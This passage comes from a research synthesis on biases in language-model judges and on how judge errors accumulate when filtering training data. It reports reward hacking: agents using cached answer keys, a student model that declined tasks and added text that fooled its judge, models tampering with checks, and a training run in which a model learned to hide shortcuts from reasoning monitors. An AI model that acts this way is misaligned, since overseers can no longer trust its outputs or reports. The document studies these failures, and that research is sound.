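Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a leniency bias in models that judge code quality. These judges give too much credit for idiomatic names, clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that a reader can find only by working out how the code will run. Measuring this bias requires independent scores for the same work. Wahi used 54 software repositories, but engineers scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39.

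An accident in an early prototype shows how poorly one judge matched the reference scores. A second model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and the system kept whichever version came closest to the references on a five-point scale. At one point the optimizer replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because the original judge had given many 4s and 5s, while the human average was closer to 3. Giving every repository a 3 was slightly more accurate than having the judge read the code, so the system adopted the placeholder.

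Wahi also reports failures that began outside the judge. Some agents found cached answer keys and passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68%. In another case, a corrupted label led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules to make its output match the label. Wahi's account is a field report rather than a benchmark, and its test suites had 9 to 100 cases. It is good evidence that such failures happen in production, but it cannot show how often.

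A lenient judge with a fixed threshold will pass too much work of every kind, including neat code with serious defects. Even without leniency, absolute scores can be hard to interpret. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, the weakest model's answers received 66% of the available points but mostly ranked near the bottom. A score of 3 out of 5 has no fixed meaning, so developers need to choose the threshold using labelled examples.

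### Giving the score before the explanation

If a judge gives its score first, the explanation that follows cannot influence that score. Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 10.5 points, for less than twice the computation. It also made the judge less susceptible to padding, raising its consistency from 73.9% to 83.5%. Wahi rewrote a judge's rubric over six rounds to improve its agreement with reference scores, but progress stalled, and the only reliable gain came from constraining the order of the judge's output.

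Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared three prompts on five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The judges mostly compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither deserved to win. The first prompt asked for a direct verdict, and the second added four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency). The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, worked in stages:

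1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations as evidence, and gives no verdict.
2. The notes are now fixed, and the judge scores each summary from them alone.
3. The scores determine the verdict.

In one test, the judges first saw false author labels and then the true ones. When the labels changed, the judges reversed between 75% and 85% of their verdicts with the first two prompts and between 5% and 22% with the third.

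The criteria alone made length bias worse. Padding one summary raised its share of the verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points with the direct prompt, by 9 to 14 points with the criteria, and by at most 2 points with fixed notes. One likely reason is that the criteria prompt still put the verdict before the explanation, so the judge wrote nothing about the criteria before giving its verdict. Tapwal and colleagues tested only small judges and reported no confidence intervals, but the gap between 75% and 22% is too large to dismiss easily.

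The fixed notes also produced many more ties. A tie is correct for two paraphrases of the same text, but less useful to a developer who needs one winner for a preference pair.

### What debiasing gains

Soumik compares nine debiasing strategies using three sets of test questions. The largest gain in agreement with the reference labels was 11.5 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 4. The same strategy improved agreement by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a different one improved it by 7.3 for Claude. These three gains remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but gains of 4.7 points for Flash and 4.5 for Llama do not. Any improvement in Gemini Pro and GPT-4o was small enough to be chance.

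Gemini 2.5 Flash with a low-cost combination of debiasing strategies performed best, agreeing with the labels 71.0% of the time at about a tenth of a cent per judgment. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same combination reached 69.5% and cost about 15 times as much. Debiasing can therefore help more than switching to a more expensive judge. The best configuration still disagreed with the labels on 29% of comparisons, although some of that may reflect differences in taste.

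### Self-preference on objective criteria

Developers often use the same model, or two models from one family, to write examples and to judge them. Self-preference is therefore a particular concern for training data, but it is hard to measure because a judge that usually picks its own answers may just write better ones.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by using criteria that a program can check. Some came from an instruction-following benchmark (for example, "no commas"), and others were unit tests for code. For each judge J, they calculated:

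ratio = O(J, J) / mean of O(J, G)

Here O(J, G) is the rate at which judge J wrongly passes answers from model G on criteria they fail, and the mean covers models from other families. A ratio of 1 means the judge wrongly passes its own failures at the same rate as the average for those other models.

On code, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78, GPT-OSS-120B's was 5.97 and GPT-5's was 20.15. On the instruction-following benchmark, 11 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were clearly above 1.

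GPT-5 judged 97% of the code criteria correctly, so the 20-fold ratio may partly reflect a very low error rate on other models' code. If GPT-5 wrongly passed 0.5% of the failed tests in other models' code, for instance, it would have wrongly passed 10% of those in its own. A filter that uses GPT-5 to judge only its own code would still have the higher error rate, and a developer who had tested the judge only on other models' code would not know about it.

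The same study covers HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective. No program can check these criteria, so the study used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated its own outputs by about 4. Five of the 12 judges had ratios below 1, which means they graded their own outputs more harshly. The bias was stronger for criteria that describe undesirable features and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals, and weaker for accuracy.

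Pombal and colleagues also found that judges showed much more self-preference when comparing two answers than when checking criteria or scoring one answer at a time. Using a panel of judges from different model families reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

### Is the judge recognising its own work?

A high ratio doesn't prove that a judge favours its own answers because they are its own. When GPT-5's code fails a test, GPT-5 has probably misinterpreted something, and it may repeat that error when it judges the code. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists when they control for task difficulty and judge quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tests the alternative explanation more directly.

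They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and another model had answered correctly, and measured how often the judge chose its own wrong answer over the correct one. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer and measured again. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates. Suppose a judge's own answer to the tank problem is 25 litres, and it chooses this over the correct 20 litres 50% of the time. If it also chooses another model's wrong answer 45% of the time, its self-preference is 5 points, and the other 45 points come from its inability to identify the correct answer.

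On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, this control removed an average of 98.76% of the measured self-preference. The 11 judges' average vote for their own wrong answers was 39%, 2 points higher than for another model's wrong answers. Across all the datasets, the control removed 89.6% of the self-preference.

Individual results differ widely from the near-zero average. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B was still 20 points more likely to vote for its own inferior answer than for another model's, though this figure is based on only 20 questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same gap remained at 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 19 for Qwen2.5-72B. On news summaries, GPT-4 was about 20 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. The near-zero average may not apply to current models, because all the judges are from older generations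 and the larger ones kept more of the bias in several cases.

Yang and colleagues compared answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 general requests, and two answers counted as equal if their scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. The researchers measured how often each model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when neither was its own.

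Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against 42%. Four of the nine that favoured others chose mostly by the order of the answers, so their results are weak evidence about self-preference. The findings of self-preference also depend on how GPT-5 and Gemini scored the answers. If they underrated LongCat's answers, some of LongCat's preference for its own answers would be justified.

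Yang and colleagues changed the prompt for judges with a strong bias in either direction. The judge had to pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of these picks decided the overall winner. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

### Self-preference in current models

The newest judges still rank their own answers higher than other judges do. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, all eight models did so, even though the answers were anonymous. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are slightly too high, because the other seven judges also move their own answers up, which pushes the rest down. If all eight had the same bias, this would account for about an eighth of the gap.

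Telling the judges which model had written each answer made little difference. When Ansari and colleagues did so, the average gap on the same questions fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The judges seem to respond to something in the text, such as its style or its choice of evidence. They may also agree with the medical claims in their own answers, and the study did not control for that.

Rankings and scores can show opposite biases. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5, presumably because it scores all answers strictly. It would therefore favour its own answers in a best-of-N selection that includes other models' answers, but might reject more of them than another judge would when filtering by a fixed score threshold.

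Judges may also prefer generated answers to human ones. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), who found this preference in judges of clinical answers. It seemed to depend more on an answer's length and language than on whether the judge could distinguish human answers from generated ones. In a data set that mixes human and generated examples, a filter with this preference would remove too many of the human ones.

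These studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Roytburg and colleagues subtract every mistake that the judge would also make about another model's wrong answer, whereas the ratios and rankings include at least some of those mistakes. For a data filter, the total number of mistakes matters most. If Qwen2.5-72B filtered its own mathematics traces, it would let flawed ones through whether it favoured them or could not solve the problem.

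The right remedy for self-preference depends on its cause. A judge from another model family should help if the cause is a shared style, but it will help with a shared gap in knowledge only if it can solve the problems that the generator gets wrong. Longer reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced the bias in some judges but increased it in the Qwen models, and Pombal and colleagues saw no benefit from it on the instruction-following benchmark.

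### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour text that it did not write, if the text comes from a student model trained on data from a model related to the judge. This bias is called preference leakage. If a developer generates training data with GPT-4o and then has GPT-4o grade the student, the data will look better than it is. If the student writes new examples in a later round, a related judge that filters them could overrate them too.

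Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three generators then judged the students in pairs. For two judges i and j, the leakage score is:

PLS = ½ [(WR(i,i) − AVG(i,j)) / AVG(i,j) + (WR(j,j) − AVG(j,i)) / AVG(j,i)]

Here WR(i,j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of generator i, and AVG(i,j) is the mean of WR(i,i) and WR(i,j). If each student has a win rate of 60% under its own judge and 40% under the other judge, the score is 20%.

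The next table shows how the score depends on the relationship between generator and judge. The students were copies of Mistral 7B. The data came from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, except in the second row.

| Relation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Generator and judge are the same model | 23.6% |
| The generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
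| Same developer but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Leakage scores between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7% for two students. The score measures only how far two judges disagree, so it will be low for judges with similar preferences even if both are biased.

A judge that only selects data seems to pass on less of its preferences than a model that writes the data. When the related model only picked the better of two existing answers for preference training, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. This is encouraging for filters, but the experiment covers a single round of selection, and the student had first trained on human-written text.

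When asked whether a response came from its own student, each judge was right between 41% and 53% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart identified which one had written a response 82.4% of the time, so the generators had left traces in the students' writing. Rewriting the responses to remove traces of style reduced the leakage between a GPT and a Gemini judge from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing traces of format reduced it to 9.8%.

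Telling GPT-4 about its bias towards models trained on its outputs did not reduce the bias. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from such a model, then measured the gap between GPT-4's mistakes in favour of these models and its mistakes against them. The gap was 17.8 points with an ordinary prompt, 18.3 with a debiasing instruction, and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned before judging. Only adjusting the scores with a separate set of labelled examples reduced the gap substantially, to 7.3. Evaluating these models with a judge from an unrelated model family is probably simpler.

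### Why a judge's reasons do not reveal its bias

Developers often ask a judge to explain its verdicts, then read a sample of the explanations. This can reveal criteria the judge misread, but it is a poor way to find bias. In their tests with author and date labels, Marioriyad and colleagues also asked for a brief reason for each choice. None of the reasons mentioned a label, even when swapping the labels moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 points. The judges cited clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

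The judge's explanation can omit what actually changed the verdict without any concealment, because the explanation is just more generated text and nothing in the process makes it report the real cause. The prompt also asked for the choice before the reason, so the judge only had to produce a plausible justification for a choice it had already made. Correctness and clarity were the obvious reasons to give because the prompt listed them as considerations.

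Labels can change a judge's explanation without changing its verdict. Tapwal and colleagues looked at cases where the judge reached the same verdict with and without false labels. Mistral 7B's explanations took on wording that matched the labels about 43% of the time, compared with at most 10% for Gemma, Qwen and Zephyr models of similar size. The measure relies on a rough comparison of word meanings, so the differences between judges are more informative than the exact figures.

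A filter might therefore accept the faulty tank trace because of a label that names an expert, but give only the clear working and complete answer as reasons. A developer reading that explanation would have no reason to suspect the label. Running the judge again without the label would show its effect.

A judge's explanations can still suggest which biases to test for. In BiasScope, the method of Lai and colleagues, a judge explains its mistakes in detail, and a larger model proposes biases from these explanations. The method then rewrites the wrong answers in a separate test set to appeal to each proposed bias, and keeps the bias if the judge makes more mistakes than it did on the original answers. This found 14 biases in Qwen3-8B and 48 in the much weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B, including a preference for novel information and one for answers that copy the source's exact wording. Any increase in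 the error rate is enough to confirm a bias, so some of these biases may be noise.

Ten of the biases found in the 1.5-billion-parameter model also affected much stronger judges. On a test set built from them, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 did so 20.4% of the time. Lai and colleagues kept only examples that Qwen3-32B had already misjudged in both answer orders, so these figures are not ordinary error rates. Still, they show that a developer can look for biases with a small, cheap model and then test the filter's own judge for the same ones.

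## How selection concentrates a judge's mistakes

With the same error rates, a judge can accept a set with few flawed examples when most candidates are sound, and a mostly flawed set when most candidates are flawed. Sampling more attempts per problem makes this worse because it brings in problems that the generator rarely solves.

### The residual error share

Let a be the share of candidates that are sound, s the share of sound candidates that the judge accepts, and f the false acceptance rate. As a fraction of all candidates, the judge accepts as sound ones and (1 − a)f flawed ones, so the flawed share of the accepted data is:

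residual error share = (1 − a)f / (as + (1 − a)f)

The table applies this to 1,000 candidates and a judge with s = 0.95 and f = 0.30.

| | a = 0.7 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound candidates accepted | 665 of 700 | 190 of 200 |
| Flawed candidates accepted | 90 of 300 | 240 of 800 |
| Residual error share | 12% | 56% |
| Agreement with the truth | 87.5% | 75% |

More than half of the accepted data is flawed, despite an agreement rate of 75%. Of the 750 correct verdicts in that column, 560 are rejections, and the student model never trains on rejected examples.

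The filter multiplies the ratio of flawed to sound examples by f/s, which is 0.32 for this judge. When 70% of candidates are sound (a = 0.7), the ratio falls from 0.43 to 0.14. When 20% are sound (a = 0.2), it falls only from 4 to 1.26. To get the harder set down to 12% flawed, the developer would need a judge that accepts about 3% of flawed candidates instead of 30%. Accepting every sound candidate would barely help, because 55% of the accepted examples would still be flawed.

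### Error rates of real checks

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checks used as rewards in reinforcement learning. It reports that rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while judge models that write out a verdict mostly err by accepting wrong ones. The table uses three of the review's pairs of error rates, and the last two columns apply the formula above.

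| Check | False acceptance | False rejection | Flawed share at a = 0.7 | Flawed share at a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer match, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model as verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 15% | 62% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 1% | 12% |

The zeros in the first row cover only wrong final answers, not faulty reasoning. The AceMath figures come from answers that researchers corrupted on purpose, and natural errors may be harder to spot.

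At a = 0.7, the language model verifier judges answers correctly more often than AceMath does (79% against 72%), but the data it keeps has about ten times the share of flawed answers. AceMath discards two in five sound answers, but a developer with plenty of candidates would probably accept that loss to get cleaner data.

Tests that run code also vary in reliability. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, accepted 15.3% of the samples that a larger set of tests rejected, though inspection found that only about half of those samples were wrong. Of the tests that language models wrote to repair a weak test suite, 61.9% had the opposite fault and rejected the reference solution.

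A judge's error rates can also change with the material. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that rejected 49% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. In the worked example, if the judge accepts only 51% of correct responses on the harder set (s = 0.51) instead of 95%, the share of errors among the responses it accepts rises from 56% to 70%.

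The same judge accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak generators and 83% from strong ones. Suppose a developer replaces a generator that gives sound answers 70% of the time, and the judge's false acceptance rate rises from 32% to 83%. If the judge still accepts 95% of sound answers (s = 0.95), the new generator would have to give sound answers 86% of the time to keep the share of wrong answers among those accepted from rising.

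### Why more attempts let in more flaws

Best-of-N selection gives the judge more chances to accept a flawed solution to a hard problem. Suppose the generator cannot solve a problem, and the judge has a 5% chance of accepting each flawed attempt, independently of the others. With 16 attempts, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Easy problems usually enter the data set on the first attempt, so the extra sampling mostly adds hard ones.

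The 56% is probably too high for a real judge, because its errors on the same problem tend to be correlated. It may accept nearly every attempt at some problems and none at others, so repeated attempts are not fully independent.

When the judge gives scores instead of a pass or fail, keeping only the top-scoring trace can also select for mistakes the judge misses. On an easy problem, several sound traces compete for the top score, but on a hard one all 16 may be flawed, and the winner is then the trace whose flaw the judge is worst at detecting. For example, if a generator can't multiply 5 by 8, most of its traces for the tank problem will give the wrong number of litres and score badly, so a trace whose errors cancel to give the right number will stand out.

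*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for mathematical data. Among first accepted solutions that appear at the Nth attempt, the expected share of false acceptances rises with N. A long run of failures suggests that the generator cannot solve the problem and that the check accepted a wrong solution by mistake, even though later attempts are no worse than earlier ones.

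The proof assumes that the check accepts every sound solution (s = 1) and has the same f on every problem. Before seeing any attempts, it treats every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then updates on one acceptance in N attempts and averages the residual error share over the remaining uncertainty. The average works out to a short formula:

expected flawed share = Nf / (1 + Nf)

With f = 0.05, the share is 9% for problems that needed two attempts, 17% for four, 29% for eight and 44% for 16. As N grows, the share approaches 100% for any f above zero, though more slowly with a better check.

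### What experts found in accepted solutions

Rao and colleagues tested the prediction on solutions by Qwen3-8B, which attempted each problem up to eight times. They accepted or rejected each attempt by answer matching. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, because their training method needs one of each. Three mathematicians with doctorates then read 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group they came from. Two judge models read 1,000 from each group.

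The instructions to the judge models required sound reasoning as well as a correct conclusion, so a lucky guess counted as wrong. The table gives the share of accepted solutions that each reader found wrong.

| Reader | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

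All three readers found more wrong solutions where the generator had needed more attempts. With 100 solutions per group, the experts' rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance. The pattern also fits the formula reasonably well. With an f of 0.17, the formula gives error rates of 25% for two attempts, 34–40% for three to four and 46–58% for five to eight.

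The gap between the experts and the judge models matters at least as much for a data filter. If the experts were right, Qwen2.5-72B missed at least 73% of the flawed solutions in every group, and more if some of the solutions it rejected were sound. Using it as a second filter on the hardest group would remove 12.6% of the solutions, but at least 42% of the remaining ones would be flawed. With the DeepSeek model, at least 33% of the remaining solutions would be flawed.

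Only one expert read each solution, so the study didn't measure how often experts disagree, and the experts may have applied a stricter standard than the judges. Both judge models are old, and a current one would presumably find more of the errors. Even so, a developer who relied on Qwen2.5-72B to audit this data would have estimated that about an eighth of the hardest group was flawed, while the experts judged about half of it to be flawed.

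### What extra attempts did for training

More flawed examples do not necessarily make a student model worse, since extra sampling also supplies more data. Rao and colleagues trained models on preference pairs in four rounds, and the current model generated the new attempts in each round. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 17.9 before training.

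| Attempts per problem | Preference pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,246 | 21.7 |
| 4 | 9,692 | 21.1 |
| 8 | 13,224 | 20.6 |
| 16 | 16,241 | 20.7 |

Sixteen attempts gave three times as many pairs as two attempts but a score one point lower. The first round with 16 attempts had reached 21.5, so the later rounds made the model slightly worse. Rao and colleagues blame lucky guesses among the accepted solutions, but they also give a second reason that would apply even with a perfect check. A solution that the model produces once in 16 attempts has a low probability under the model, and learning to produce it requires a larger change to the model. By their measure, training with 16 attempts changed the model more than twice as much as training with two.

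Other results from the same study weaken the case that false acceptances harm training. With 5,000 training pairs for every method, the score was 21.3 with two or four attempts and 21.4 with eight or 16. If false acceptances did serious harm, pairs from 16 attempts should have produced a lower score. Qwen3-4B improved from 56.7 to 57.8 with more attempts, and Qwen3-8B scored about the same with two attempts as with 16. The audit is good evidence that more attempts let in more flawed solutions, but the training results don't establish how much this matters.

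The same tension appeared when the researchers replaced the reference answer with 0 for 20% of the problems. With 16 attempts, the search found a solution matching the false answer 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% for two attempts. But after four rounds, the model trained with 16 attempts scored 19.1 and the one trained with two scored 12.7. Rao and colleagues think two attempts left too few useful pairs. Their own method samples only two attempts and corrects failed ones instead of searching for rare successes.

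### Random mistakes and repeatable ones

Repeated selection with an imperfect judge can improve the data, provided the judge's mistakes are random. A judge with s = 0.95 and f = 0.30 gives sound answers an average reward of 0.95 and flawed ones 0.30. Sound answers still earn more, but the difference is 0.65 instead of the 1 that a perfect judge would give. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one of the studies they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. The tolerance depends on the model, and Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed at 30%.

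A judge's mistakes are much more damaging when the student model can learn to cause them, even if they are rare at first. Some judges accept certain inputs for no good reason. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which a reward that wrongly accepted any answer with a certain feature reduced a model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not learn to exploit this kind of error when it occurred only half the time.

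A simplified calculation shows how the two kinds of mistake develop over repeated rounds of filtering and training. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of sound answers and 30% of ordinary flawed ones, but always accepts a rare type of flawed answer that makes up 1% of the first candidates. Each new student model reproduces the mix of accepted answers exactly and generates the next candidates. Sound answers make up 20% of the first candidates on one set of problems and 0% on the other.

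| Rounds completed | Ordinary flaws, 20% sound at first | Rare type, 20% sound at first | Rare type, none sound at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 54% | 2% | 3% |
| 5 | 1% | 6% | 81% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 8% | Nearly 100% |

When the generator can produce sound answers, they displace answers with ordinary flaws within a few rounds. The rare type of flaw still becomes more common, but slowly, because the judge accepts it only a little more often than sound work. When there are no sound answers, almost all answers end up with the rare flaw. Real student models don't copy their training data exactly, so the speeds mean little, but the difference between the two sets matches a finding in the synthesis. In a study where models could tamper with the check, they learned to do so most readily when honest answers were seldom rewarded.

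The first row after the start applies to a developer who filters data once, and the rare type barely matters there. It matters more with each further round, and reinforcement learning runs for hundreds or thousands of steps.

### Long optimisation against a judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study from Meta and Yale, followed this process over up to 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. It used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge, treating its scores from 0 to 9 as the truth, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Each Qwen3 judge then supplied the reward for training student models on general requests, and the gold judge scored the students' answers to 1,000 new requests during training.

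When judges gave only a score, the students' reward rose almost to the maximum, while their score from the gold judge peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but the decline occurred at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. When judges reasoned before scoring, the students' scores from the gold judge kept improving if the judges had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning.

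The judges' agreement with the gold judge would not have predicted this. The table gives that agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell |
| Qwen3-14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasons first, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
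| Qwen3-4B, reasons first, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| Qwen3-8B, reasons first, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

Students trained with the highest-agreement judge declined, while those trained with the lowest-agreement judge improved. Agreement is measured on a fixed set of ordinary answers, but training moves a student model towards the kinds of answers the judge handles worst. Rubrics from the gold judge raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement but did not stop the decline. This is consistent with the exploitation that other researchers found when they trained models on rubric scores.

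The improvement with reasoning judges turned out to be false. The gold judge's score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a student from late in training, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently declined the task and added text that misled the judge into approving. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the judge still failed to detect it.

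The same student did well on a public benchmark that used a different judge, GPT-4.1. On creative writing it won 89.6% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o4-mini (79.8%). On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored only 39.1%, while a student trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86.2%. Students based on the two Qwen models did much worse on the benchmark, so the outcome depends partly on the model being trained.

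Neither GPT-OSS-120B nor GPT-4.1 supplied the reward for these students, so approval from a second judge is weak evidence that an answer is good once a model has trained for long against the first. These models are all older than today's best, and a stronger judge might have caught the problem. But the gold judge was far larger than the 8-billion-parameter student that fooled it, and the students found the weakness without anyone pointing it out.

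A data filter would have the same problem if a developer trained a generator against a judge and then filtered the generator's output with a similar judge. The filter would approve the answers that training had made common.

### Penalties on what a trace admits

Selection can also hide a fault from the judge without removing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and separate from any production model. The measurements come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

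During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1), while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although the comparison includes only two runs.

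A one-off filter can have a similar effect without any learning. Suppose a judge rejects every trace in which the generator admits to a shortcut. If shortcuts were admitted at the rate seen at the start of Google's run, the filter would remove 88.8% of them and leave only those that were not admitted. One generator might write "I can't work out 5 × 8, so I'll choose a number that gives 20 litres", and another might write 5 × 8 = 30 and 60 − 30 = 20. The judge would reject the first trace and keep the second, so the student model would see only shortcuts that go unmentioned.

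## What accepted flaws do to the trained model

Flawed examples do not always harm the student model that trains on them. Students have learned to answer correctly after training on reasoning traces with wrong steps, and even on traces from other problems. Because a student can answer correctly with unsound reasoning, the harm depends partly on whether the developer needs only correct answers. Some properties of training data also produce no visible flaw for a judge to reject.

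### When the goal is right answers

Developers usually discard traces that end in a wrong answer. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained models on them instead. They used Gemma-2-27B to generate 64 solutions to each training problem, then built one set from solutions with right answers and another from solutions with wrong answers. For code, a wrong answer meant a program that failed at least one test. The table shows the best accuracy that the small student model, Gemma-2-2B, reached after training on each set or on human-written solutions.

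| Task | Human-written | Generated, wrong answers | Generated, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown (reach a target number) | none available | 16% | 36% |

Training on wrong traces worked better than training on human-written solutions on all three tasks where human solutions were available. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because many wrong traces contain mostly sound steps, and because generated text is closer to what the student would write, which makes it easier to learn from. Human solutions to the MATH problems did start with a higher training loss (0.86, compared with 0.58 for the wrong traces), meaning they were harder for the student to predict.

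To test the second reason, the researchers had the generator reword the human solutions without changing their content. This raised the MATH score of a larger student, Gemma-2-9B, from 30% to 37%, above the 34% it reached with correct generated traces. But the reworded text was only slightly easier for a base model to predict, with a perplexity of 3.87 instead of 4.00, so closeness may not explain the whole gain.

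A data filter chooses among traces from one generator rather than between human and generated solutions. When the traces came from one generator, training on those with right answers worked better on three of the four tasks. On Countdown, which requires an exact sequence of operations, it more than doubled the student's accuracy. On GSM8K, the exception, the difference was two points after training on only 594 examples.

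The kind of flaw also matters. Chandra and colleagues had the generator write deliberately bad MATH solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with the correct traces.

| Share of deliberately bad traces | Accuracy of Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

After training on only bad traces, the student solved fewer problems than the 12% it had solved before training. All the mixtures had about the same starting loss, so differences in how closely they resembled the student's own writing cannot explain the decline. With 500 test problems, the first drop could be partly due to chance, but the whole decline is too large to be explained that way.

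Ordinary wrong traces gave 19%, about the same as the mixture in which a quarter of the traces were bad, probably because their errors were often small. The researchers read ten of Gemma's traces with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. Filtering by final answer would discard the six and keep the four. Chandra and colleagues also cite work by Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in which models tolerated many isolated errors but were sensitive to even a few that corrupted all the later steps.

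### Traces from other problems

Some student models have learned from traces unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, and a correct path. In a second version of the data, they swapped the traces between mazes but kept each maze's correct path.

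| Training data | First maze type, solved | Second maze type, solved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 89.1% |

A model trained on the first maze type without traces solved only 10.0%. So the traces helped a great deal, even when they described a different maze. The swapped models never wrote a valid trace.

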